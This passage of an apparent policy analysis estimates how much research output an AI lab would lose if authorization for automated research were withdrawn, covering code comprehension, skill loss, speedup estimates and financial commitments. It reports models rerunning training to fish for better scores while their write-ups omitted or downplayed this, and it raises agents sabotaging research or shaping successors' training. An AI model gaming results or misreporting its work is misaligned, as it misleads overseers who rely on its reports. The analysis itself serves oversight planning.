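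That is still a problem for understanding, because the same effort now has to cover far more code. But fewer comments could also mean that the code has fewer faults, or that more of the lines come from automatically generated files, which the study did not exclude. Lab staff may understand their code better than open-source contributors do, because they work together full time and have more reason to know the system, or they may understand it less well, because they have the best agents and the most pressure to use them.

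### Whether people can maintain code that AI wrote

The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers Claude's code to have been somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and "roughly at parity" by mid-2026, and expects it to be strictly better within the year. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

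If Anthropic is right, a lab that lost its agents would at least not be left with badly written code, which is harder to learn. Parity in quality addresses the concern about technical debt, but people can still fail to understand excellent code if they have never worked on it.

The best trial of whether AI makes code harder to maintain found no sign that it does. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) had 76 people, most of them professional developers, add a feature to a web application, about half of them with AI. They randomly assigned the resulting code to 75 other developers, who extended it without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for code from the AI group and 173 minutes for the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56), and the plausible range for the AI group's code runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the extended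 code didn't differ significantly either.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, and it took place in late 2024, before coding agents became common. It is also limited as evidence about revocation, because everyone in the second group was unfamiliar with the code, whoever had written it. Borg and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of unfamiliar code, whereas a lab's usual alternative to agents' code is code that its own people wrote and remember.

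Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how much that familiarity helps people find errors. Each of their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and developers, wrote one short piece of code by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces, and in a third that the participant had never seen, and timed the participant's search for them.

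| Participant's history with the code | Time to write it | Planted errors found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it by hand | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 32.5 s |
| Wrote it with AI | 14 min 31 s | 80% | 41.6 s |
| Had never seen it | None | 66.9% | 87.2 s |

Participants understood code they had made with AI less well than code they had made alone, but far better than a stranger's code. Using AI looks worthwhile here, since it saved about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute to the search for errors. But each task was a single function, participants searched for errors soon after writing the code, and the chatbot was weak enough that they had to correct it. Five participants thought their own earlier mistakes had helped them guess where errors might be. Someone who merges an agent's finished work doesn't get that help, and may be closer to a participant searching a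 stranger's code, which took more than twice as long.

An experiment with real agents supports this. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Everyone then answered questions about their own code and had to extend it with only the chatbot, which for the agent users resembled a rollback to a weak fallback model.

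The agent users built better games at first but scored much lower on the questions. They lost most of their lead in the games when they had to extend their code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how complete each game had been at the start, the agent users did worse than the others. The participants were students with an old model (GPT-4.1) and less than an hour to get to know their code, so the size of the effect won't carry over to a lab, but the pattern probably will, because the agent had done the part of the work that people learn from.

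*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) finds that in working projects, files from AI agents get fewer and smaller later changes than files from people. The agents' files may need less work, or developers may avoid them because they are hard to understand. Agents do only about 17% of the maintenance on files they created, which suggests that people do work on such code when they have to.

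### Asking an AI to explain the code

A defender of the labs could reasonably reply that Naur's second team had only documents and busy colleagues, whereas a researcher today can ask an AI what a function does, what depends on it and what would break if it changed. The AI can read a million lines quickly and answer as many questions as the researcher has. Developers already use AI this way. Borg and colleagues cite an IBM staff survey in which the main use of the company's coding assistant was understanding code, ahead of generating it.

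Storey accepts that AI can help but warns against automating understanding. A team that has an AI write explanations as well as code may seem to understand the code when it doesn't, and the debt becomes harder to notice. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave in which people who adopted AI answers with little scrutiny grew more confident even when the AI was wrong. A later paper, *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026), presents a tool in which AI suggests what a guided tour of the code should cover and looks for parts that are out of date, while people decide what matters, check the connections and write the explanation. The tool is designed to require this effort from people because it is how they learn.

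But once a lab's authorization has ended, the reply works only if the lab is still allowed to use AI to read. A drafter could easily overlook that use.

If the rules barred agents from writing code or running experiments but let them read and explain existing work, researchers could relearn the system from the agents, which would be the best tutors available. Cognitive debt would then be a serious but manageable problem. But a regulator might hesitate to allow this. If it had revoked authorization because it suspected the model of sabotaging research, it would have little reason to trust the model's explanations of code the model had written. It would also have to distinguish explaining code from writing it, which is difficult because an explanation detailed enough to copy is hardly different from code.

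If the lab may use only a fallback model, the explanations come from a more independent but less capable source. That model might handle tidy, well-documented code but struggle with the parts that most need explaining. *Codebase cognitive debt* (2026), a note by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that developers who understand a system less well are worse at guiding AI through it.

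A ban on all AI leaves people with the code, its tests and any existing explanations. Naur's argument then applies almost in full, except that the agents may have left unusually complete records. If the lab knows when authorization will expire, it could have its agents write more records beforehand. These might still lack the reasons for a decision, which Storey says are hard and sometimes impossible to recover later.

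Whether a lab can understand its own code after authorization is withdrawn depends on which AI it may still use to read that code. Permission to use AI for reading code would probably help the lab recover more than any other exemption of similar scope.

### Relearning, rewriting and retraining

How much the loss of understanding matters also depends on what the lab has to repair.

People can relearn much of the code. Code that someone at the lab directed closely is the easiest, since people in the trial by Oertel and colleagues kept most of their understanding of code they had made with AI. Well-tested code with a clear structure should be next. Bodkin and colleagues propose two months as a reasonable deadline for a team to re-establish its understanding of an important system after the expert on it leaves. Nobody has measured how long this takes, and a lab would have to do it for many systems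 at once, perhaps with no expert to ask. An experiment that nobody followed is often easier to handle, because people can run it again if the lab kept the data and settings and has the computing power.

Some code isn't worth relearning, and for that code Naur's advice to start afresh makes sense. Storey suggests that teams regain their understanding of a feature by having an agent rebuild it in a different way. This takes little effort now but would be impossible after a full withdrawal. Rewriting by hand is slow. Lopopolo estimates that the OpenAI team built its product in about a tenth of the time that hand-written code would have taken. If that is right, the same team would have needed around four years to write it by hand. A rewrite could be much smaller, since people could leave out what they didn't need and reuse older code that they still understood. Even so, a lab could rewrite only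 a few important systems this way.

Trained models are the hardest to repair, because fixing the code that produced a model doesn't change the model. Suppose an agent wrote a filter for training data that wrongly discarded a whole category of documents, or a scoring program that rewarded the wrong answers. A researcher who found the fault could correct the code in an afternoon, but every model trained with the faulty version would keep what it had learned. Bodkin and colleagues note that such flaws are costly because they require retraining, and that the lab may never detect them. Pistillo and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could deliberately shape its successor's training so that the successor is misaligned too. In either case, the lab would have to understand the training code before safely running it again.

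This also affects which fallback model a lab could trust. The Decoder reports that Claude's share of the code going into Anthropic's production codebase rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% by mid-2026. For a fallback from when people still wrote nearly all of its code, Anthropic would have to go back to about Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could handle tasks of about an hour and a half. Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, could work for at least 16 hours.

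## How much output a lab would lose, and for how long

After a withdrawal, a lab would lose its agents and also be slowed by faded skills and unfamiliar code. No lab appears to have published an estimate of the combined effect, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of its size.

### A rough calculation

Set a lab's research output before automation at 1, where output means progress per month on whatever measure the lab or its regulator cares about. With agents, output rises to m. If the agents then have to stop, it falls to r:

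r = s × k × c

- s is the number of research staff relative to the old level, so it can be more than 1.
- k is the share of their old skill that the staff still have.
- c is the share of the lab's systems that people can work on without agents.

The lab's dependence is then 1 − r/m.

Suppose agents have doubled a lab's output (m = 2) and the research staff is the same size as before (s = 1). The staff have kept 90% of their skill and can work on 70% of the systems. Output falls from 2 to 1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, a loss of 68.5%. If they had kept all their skill and could work on every system, output would fall to 1, a loss of 50%.

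Output should then recover as people practice and relearn the code. For simplicity, we assume the gap between 0.63 and 1 closes exponentially with a time constant of nine months, or by about a tenth each month. Output after t months is then 1 − 0.37 × e^(−t/9), which is about 0.73 after three months and 0.9 after about twelve. With a time constant of three months, the lab would reach 0.9 in about four months. With a time constant of eighteen months, it would take almost two years.

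A recovery time means little without a stated level of output that counts as recovered. In this example, the lab gets most of the way back to its old output within a year, but it will not return to 2, its level with agents, unless it hires many more people or finds better methods.

In the first year, the lab would do about 9.5 months of research, measured at its pace before agents, instead of the 24 months it would have done with them. Of the missing 14.5 months, 12 come from losing the agents' speed and only about 2.5 from faded skills and unfamiliar code. Keeping staff in practice and code well understood could therefore prevent at most about a sixth of the first-year loss. That share is higher when agents help less. At m = 1.3, the same 2.5 months would be about 40% of the loss.

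The immediate loss changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Case | m | s | k | c | Output after withdrawal | Immediate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 68.5% |
| Skills and understanding intact | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| Agents help less | 1.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 51.5% |
| Agents help more | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 79.0% |
| Half as many staff again | 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 52.8% |
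| Skills badly faded | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 79.0% |
| Most systems unfamiliar | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 82.0% |

The decimals come from the arithmetic and don't indicate accuracy. Nobody has measured k or c at an AI lab, and the nine months is a guess. It may be too long for skills, which experienced people probably recover in weeks or months, and too short for code if a lab has to relearn hundreds of systems at once.

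Staff numbers are easier to find but hard to convert into a value of s. Setting s to 5 in the main example, to match the growth in Anthropic's total headcount since 2024, gives an output of 3.15 after withdrawal, which leads to the absurd result that the lab would speed up by losing its agents. Some of that growth was outside research, and researchers share a limited supply of computing power, so doubling their number doesn't double progress. The effective value of s at a lab that has grown this fast is probably above 1 but far below 5.

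The formula also treats c as a simple proportion, which could overstate or understate the loss. A lab could lose less than 30% of its output at c = 0.7 by moving people from systems they don't understand to ones they do. But each step of research depends on the others, so if nobody understands the system that runs training, almost everything might stop at the same value of c.

### How much faster agents make research

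Lab employees give high estimates of how much AI increases their output. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 of its staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and the median estimate was that it multiplied their output by four. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the real number is a bit lower and cites METR research showing that developers tend to overestimate such gains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put the multiplier at 12 on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

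METR (2026) had already objected to this kind of evidence in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, both because of the survey's sample and framing and because METR's own research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Even perfectly calibrated answers wouldn't give m, because personal productivity can rise much faster than the company's progress. Someone who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail.

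OpenAI asked its staff a more useful question: how much of their team's headcount would they hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents? The median answer among 101 respondents was 40%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60 people with agents then produce as much as 100 without them. That implies an m of about 1.7 and a 40% loss of output for a team that lost its agents but kept its skills. These answers are only opinions about a trade nobody had to make, but having to weigh agents against colleagues probably discouraged extreme answers.

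In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, a confidential version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the confidential version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two."

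METR's assessment took 11 weeks and included interviews with roughly 15 employees. Its main benchmark evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

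The next table shows how much output a lab would lose under each estimate if its people had lost no skill and understood all of its systems. In that case, the fraction lost is 1 − 1/m.

| Evidence | Speedup (m) | Loss with skills and understanding intact |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 92% |
| Anthropic staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 75% |
| OpenAI survey on trading headcount for agents | About 1.7 | 40% |
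| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 47% (33% to 64%) |
| METR's range across other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | 9% to 66% |
| METR's estimate including other labs' models | 1.4 | 29% |

METR's result surprised its own team, which had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. Part of the difference comes from Anthropic's unreleased models. Including them raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders who looked only at public models had less reason to see a lasting change.

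So 2 is a reasonable working figure for Anthropic, though 1.3 would not be very surprising. The figure of 2 still needs some adjustment before it can be used to estimate the effect of a withdrawal.

The acceleration includes progress that didn't come from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimates, the lab would keep the other 20% after a withdrawal. If people's skills and understanding were intact, output would then fall from 2 to about 1.2, a loss of 40% instead of 50%. With the main example's values for skill and code, it would fall to about 0.76, a loss of 62%.

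The choice of baseline, by contrast, makes METR's figure understate the loss from a ban on all AI assistance. METR compared the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already used AI, including coding agents from early 2025. A full ban would therefore push the lab below that baseline. METR's figure fits better with a withdrawal that lets the lab keep a model from that period. News coverage sometimes omits these details. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the company as developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR's baseline covers a longer period and its estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

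Those tasks have clear answers that a program can grade, and AI labs may have improved less at open-ended work. If so, m is lower for the research a regulator may care about most. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger than it was.

The estimate will go out of date quickly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. If m rose from 2 to 4 while people kept all their skills, the loss from a withdrawal would rise from 50% to 75%. A lab can therefore become more dependent between renewals even if it trains its staff well.

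### Which work would suffer most

A single value of m hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at most checks on training runs but fail at most complex inference coding. People must still be doing, or at least finishing, most of the difficult inference work, so a withdrawal would change that work less. People would have to resume watching training runs, including at night, but this work is familiar, if tedious, and a lab could probably organize it within weeks.

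Agents are improving at longer tasks too. Between March and October 2026, their unaided success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

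These rates cover only work that researchers chose to give to agents, and people presumably avoid delegating tasks they expect agents to fail. So a success rate of 46% doesn't mean that agents could do 46% of all research tasks of that length. The rate also doesn't measure how much researchers depend on agents, because a failed attempt may still leave a useful draft, and a successful one may have saved ten minutes or a whole afternoon.

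A lab would probably lose least in inventing new methods. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test of whether agents could carry out research from the idea to the final result (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Owen and Bye chose a recent technique that the models had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

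Neither model came close to the human researchers' result. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

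Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A lab that relied on such agents for new ideas would need people to check every result, which would reduce the time saved.

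Newer models did better but had probably seen the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, but the model still didn't match the paper's score. Agents struggled to carry out a good idea even when they had one, so a shortage of ideas isn't their only weakness.

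This was only one task, though, with a single human method for comparison, and the models tested on the fair version are no longer the latest. OpenAI researchers said that Codex had helped generate key insights for the main training of GPT-6.2 Astra. The test is good evidence that agents couldn't yet replace inventive researchers in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about how much agents help them, which matters more for a withdrawal. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also lists creativity and judgment among agents' current limitations, and adds that computing power or the need for real-world data could slow progress even if agents overcome those limitations.

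### Why the share of code exaggerates the loss

A lab whose agents write 90% of its code would lose less than 90% of its output without them. Suppose researchers spent half their time writing code before they had agents. If agents then did all the coding instantly, output would only double, because the other work would take as long as before. Taking the agents away would then halve output. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole.

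People now seem to be the slower part of the research process. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. This also means that people still make the decisions the work depends on, even if the waiting looks inefficient.

A rollback is easier when people direct the research, because they would still know the lab's priorities, which results to trust and which ideas were promising. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed and criticized agents' research judgment. Without agents, a lab directed by people would have to work more slowly, but its people would understand the plan. If agents had also chosen the plan, people might first have to reconstruct the reasons for it.

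People can also reduce the loss by choosing experiments more carefully. One Anthropic researcher told METR that testing an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so people skipped some experiments, and that with AI they try far more. Without agents, they would start skipping experiments again, presumably the ones they thought least likely to work. A lab that ran half as many experiments would then lose less than half of its progress, though it would miss some ideas that looked bad but would have worked.

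This advantage may not last. Anthropic examined 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a poor detour. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them, compared with 51% for a model from six months earlier, The Decoder reports. Choosing only moments when people went wrong favors the AI, so the result doesn't show that it has better judgment in general. Still, the trend worries some researchers, including one at OpenAI who expressed "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

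If agents take over the choice of research direction, a rollback could become much harder, even though the share of code they write might hardly change because it is already above 90% at Anthropic. To judge how hard a rollback would be, a regulator should therefore pay more attention to who decides what to try next than to who writes the code.

### When programmers have had to work without AI

No AI lab is known to have taken coding agents away from its whole research staff, so the closest evidence comes from ordinary programmers. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for most of April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European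 countries. Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered.

The fall is unlikely to reflect only the loss of ChatGPT's help, because ChatGPT would then have had to double these developers' output within months of its release. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that looking for ways around the block also disrupted people's work. Internet searches and traffic data showed that Italians quickly turned to tools for bypassing it. The rapid recovery is therefore poor evidence that developers adapted to working without AI, since many of them may have regained access.

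A second analysis by Kreitmeir and Raschky, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found a different result. Less experienced developers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Whether the ban raised or lowered productivity seems to have depended on developers' experience and what they used the tool for.

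Italian developers in 2023 had used a chatbot for only a few months and still understood their own code, so k and c in the calculation above were both close to 1. A lab in late 2026 would start from a much worse position, so we can't use the Italian case to estimate how long its recovery would take. The study is more useful as a warning that output may recover within days of a ban because people are still using the banned tool. A regulator should check for this before concluding that they never needed the tool.

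METR's trouble recruiting developers is more recent evidence of how people feel about working without AI. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers were randomly assigned to do some tasks with AI and others without it, and found that AI made them 19% slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, a growing number of developers didn't want to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. METR was offering $50 an hour for work the developers had chosen themselves. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

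This makes m harder to measure, since the missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most. It doesn't show that the developers had become unable to do the work, because they could dislike working without AI and still be capable of it.

But a lab's output could fall if researchers who don't want to work without agents leave for a rival that still has them. If a tenth of the researchers in the main example left, s would fall to 0.9 and output after withdrawal would drop from 0.63 to 0.57. The actual loss would probably be larger, since the researchers with the most offers from rivals tend to be the ones whose departure would reduce output most.

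## Money, contracts and rivals that make stopping expensive

A fall in research output costs a lab money because its managers, investors and customers have planned on better models arriving on time. Few of these plans mention agents, but agents now do so much of the research that the plans depend on them.

### Plans that count on the next model

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes its business to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop," or recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop their own successors. By this account, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If Anthropic means this, refusing to renew its authorization for automated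 AI research would block its core business plan.

Anthropic has also told investors about restrictions it might impose on itself. Pistillo and colleagues point to the amended prospectus of November, in which the company said it may soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." The same filing mentions the possible rule on human approval of certain decisions. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Companies list many remote dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show that Anthropic expects to stop. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

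OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), describes a similar dependence on new models in *The Work Now Within Reach*. Friar writes that better models attract more use, and that the revenue pays for the research and infrastructure behind the next ones. One investment in model research supports ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the services OpenAI sells to developers. This is efficient, but a late model holds back all three at once.

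Release dates add to the pressure. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report from that month that OpenAI's leaders, wanting to avoid delays to releases, had brushed aside staff concerns that the company supervised its model tests too loosely. But the day before that report, OpenAI said it was holding back its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, so a lab can delay a release when the concern is serious enough.

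Investors expect growth that few companies ever achieve. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which Mowshowitz calls "not good growth." The company's valuation on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news, and Mowshowitz thinks the drop was that small only because people already knew its models had been through a period of problems. If the valuation can fall after revenue rises 45%, it would presumably fall much further if a regulator stopped the agents.

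Some of the agents' work is also defensive. Agents check other agents for harmful behavior, but a lab that stopped its research agents would have far fewer to monitor. Broader defensive work is harder to give up. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling the need to build defensive systems the "strongest argument" for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this circular, since the danger comes from powerful AI, but a regulator would still face the problem that attackers would keep their agents when the lab lost its own. Exempting security work would help, though it would give labs a reason to describe more of their research as security work.

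### Money already spent and bills still to pay

Anthropic has agreed to buy computing power years ahead. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's committed cloud purchases at $475 billion or more and the total, including chip leases, at up to $750 billion. Other totals range from just over $530 billion to nearly $1 trillion, presumably because they include different contracts. Anthropic must pay much of this no matter how little computing power it uses.

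In June, Anthropic's customers were contractually bound to provide about $10.8 billion in revenue, roughly 2% of its cloud commitments. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. To generate the cash for these commitments, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

It is tempting to add all these sums together and call the total the price of stopping, but they affect the decision in different ways:

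| Kind of cost | Example | What a stop changes |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent | About $7.8 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 | Nothing |
| Due whatever happens | At least $475 billion in cloud purchases | Not the bill, but possibly the lab's ability to pay it |
| Income that depends on new models | Sales to customers who can leave at short notice | The amount the lab earns |

The first row is a sunk cost. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent 48% of its $16.3 billion revenue on computing in those six months. The company can't recover that money whether it keeps its agents or gives them up, so the spending should not affect the choice, though executives may find it hard to ignore.

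The lab owes the same cloud bills with or without authorization, so they aren't a cost of stopping either. But it has to pay them out of what it earns, and a long stop could leave it short of cash. Huxiu counts over $530 billion in commitments over eight to ten years. Spread evenly, that is $13 billion to $17 billion a quarter, against revenue of roughly $17 billion in the third quarter (Tsai, 2026, *Anthropic S-1*). The actual payments probably start lower and rise.

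Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, enough to cover about two years of such payments with no revenue, leaving aside salaries and other costs. Revenue would not fall to zero, because a lab that lost authorization for automated research could still sell the models it already has. It could also use some idle research chips to serve customers, though Friar points out that training a model and running a fast agent make different demands on hardware. A 90-day stop would therefore be unlikely to bankrupt Anthropic, but a stop of several years might.

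The third row shows the cost that the stop itself adds. Suppose the stop delays the next model by two months, and all revenue growth depends on that model. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 45% in the next quarter, from $17 billion to about $24.7 billion, the delay would reduce it to about $19.2 billion, a loss of about $5.4 billion. The company would keep losing revenue in later quarters for as long as it stayed behind schedule. This estimate probably overstates the lost growth, since customers also find new uses for old models, but it leaves out any fines and the loss of customers to rivals.

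A regulator should count these losses differently from the lab, which will present them as the cost of the policy. When Anthropic pays for computing it can't use, the cloud company still receives the money, so society loses only the work the idle chips could have done. Sales that move to a competitor aren't lost to the economy either.

Anthropic's directors may also have more freedom than an ordinary board to accept such losses. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. This structure gives directors a defense if they stop automated research, but doesn't require them to stop it.

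### Why each human step costs more as the rest speeds up

Pistillo and colleagues argue that holding back from automation has an "ever-increasing opportunity cost." They reason from Amdahl's law that once agents have sped up most of a process, the remaining human steps take up most of the time.

Suppose a research project has ten steps that must be done in order. Each step takes a person ten hours, and an agent can do it in one.

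| Steps done by agents | Total time | Speed compared with people alone | Gain from handing over one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 hours | 1.0 | 10% |
| 5 | 55 hours | 1.8 | 20% |
| 8 | 28 hours | 3.6 | 47% |
| 9 | 19 hours | 5.3 | 90% |
| 10 | 10 hours | 10.0 | None left |

Each step handed from humans to agents saves nine hours. The first handover cuts the project from 100 hours to 91, which hardly matters, but the last cuts it from 19 to 10 and almost doubles the lab's speed. If agents then become twice as fast, the project takes five hours when fully automated and 14.5 with one human step, so keeping that ten-hour step makes it almost three times as long.

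This affects authorization even if nobody ever withdraws it. A condition that people must review every major experiment might be a small burden on a lab when a regulator first imposes it and a large one two renewals later, even though the rule has not changed. The lab would then have stronger reasons to lobby against the rule or let the review become a formality.

The example is exaggerated, though, because agents can't shorten every part of research. If each project also needs a 20-hour training run, the last handover cuts the total from 39 hours to 30, a 30% speedup instead of 90%. Pistillo and colleagues themselves cite an estimate, from an interview with the researcher Noam Brown, that a lab staffed by the world's most brilliant people but with a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than labs make today. People can also review one project while agents work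 on another. Human steps do delay research proportionally more as the rest speeds up, but a shortage of chips limits this effect.

### Stopping one lab or all of them

A lab that stops alone falls behind its rivals. In the main example of the loss model, the lab's output falls to 0.63 of its pre-automation level and then slowly recovers. Over a 90-day stop, it does about as much research as it did in two months before automation. A rival that keeps its agents works at twice the pre-automation pace (m = 2), so it does six months' worth. The four-month difference takes the rival two months to complete, so the lab ends the stop about two months behind.

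| Who stops for 90 days | Lab's work, in pre-automation months | Rival's work | How far the lab falls behind, at a pace of m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lab | 2.1 | 6 | About two months |
| Both, equally dependent on agents | 2.1 | 2.1 | No change |
| Both, but the rival kept its skills and understands its code | 2.1 | 3 | About two weeks |

A faster rival adds less to the delay than one might expect. At m = 4, the rival would do 12 months of work during the stop, but it would need only two and a half months to do what the lab had missed. A 90-day stop can't put the lab more than three months behind at the rival's pace, provided the lab then gets its agents back and can follow the same path.

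A two-month delay may be tolerable for the leading lab but not for one that is already struggling. A lab that stops alone also risks losing researchers, which would lengthen the delay. Some of the companies that sell Anthropic computing power, including Google and SpaceXAI, build competing models, so during a stop Anthropic would keep paying rivals while they pulled ahead.

If every lab has to stop, most of this competitive disadvantage disappears, because no lab falls behind merely by obeying. The research is still lost, and customers and patients wait longer for its results. The last row of the table suggests that a general stop also favors labs whose people stayed in practice, so labs that thought one likely would have a commercial reason to prepare for it. Each lab therefore loses much less when a regulator refuses everyone than when the regulator refuses only that lab, but the regulator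 has less reason to refuse everyone if only one lab has had an accident.

### Whether a temporary lead becomes permanent

Losing two months matters much more if the lab can never make them up. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once frontier models help build their successors. The leader would keep pulling further ahead because each better model would speed up the research that produces the next one.

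But a follower also accelerates. Suppose two labs move along the same path, one of them two months behind the other. The gap between them is four months of pre-automation work when both move at twice the pre-automation pace, and eight months when both move at four times that pace. The leader's models are then further ahead, which could matter a great deal for security or for winning a contract, but the follower still reaches each point two months after the leader. Compounding alone doesn't lengthen that delay; something must also slow the follower down, for example if the leader takes its customers and so the money for chips.

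Leads have not lasted long so far. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), investor research published in June, puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to 12 months. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), published the same month, put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that the lead "could be fleeting." According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic then struggled relative to OpenAI and others in the third quarter, partly because GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

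Customers may switch labs more slowly than benchmark rankings change. PitchBook gives Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, 54% of the enterprise coding market and argues that companies have built it so deeply into their software processes that a better rival model won't easily replace it. That would protect an established lab during a short stop, but it would also make it harder for a lab to win back any customers it did lose.

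This evidence comes mostly from a period when agents contributed less to research than they do now, so it can't rule out that a future stop would give a rival a permanent lead. Still, a lab that claims a 90-day stop would ruin it has the burden of proving that. A longer stop, or repeated ones, would be more dangerous because the lab could lose revenue, staff and access to chips at the same time.

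### Calls to slow down together

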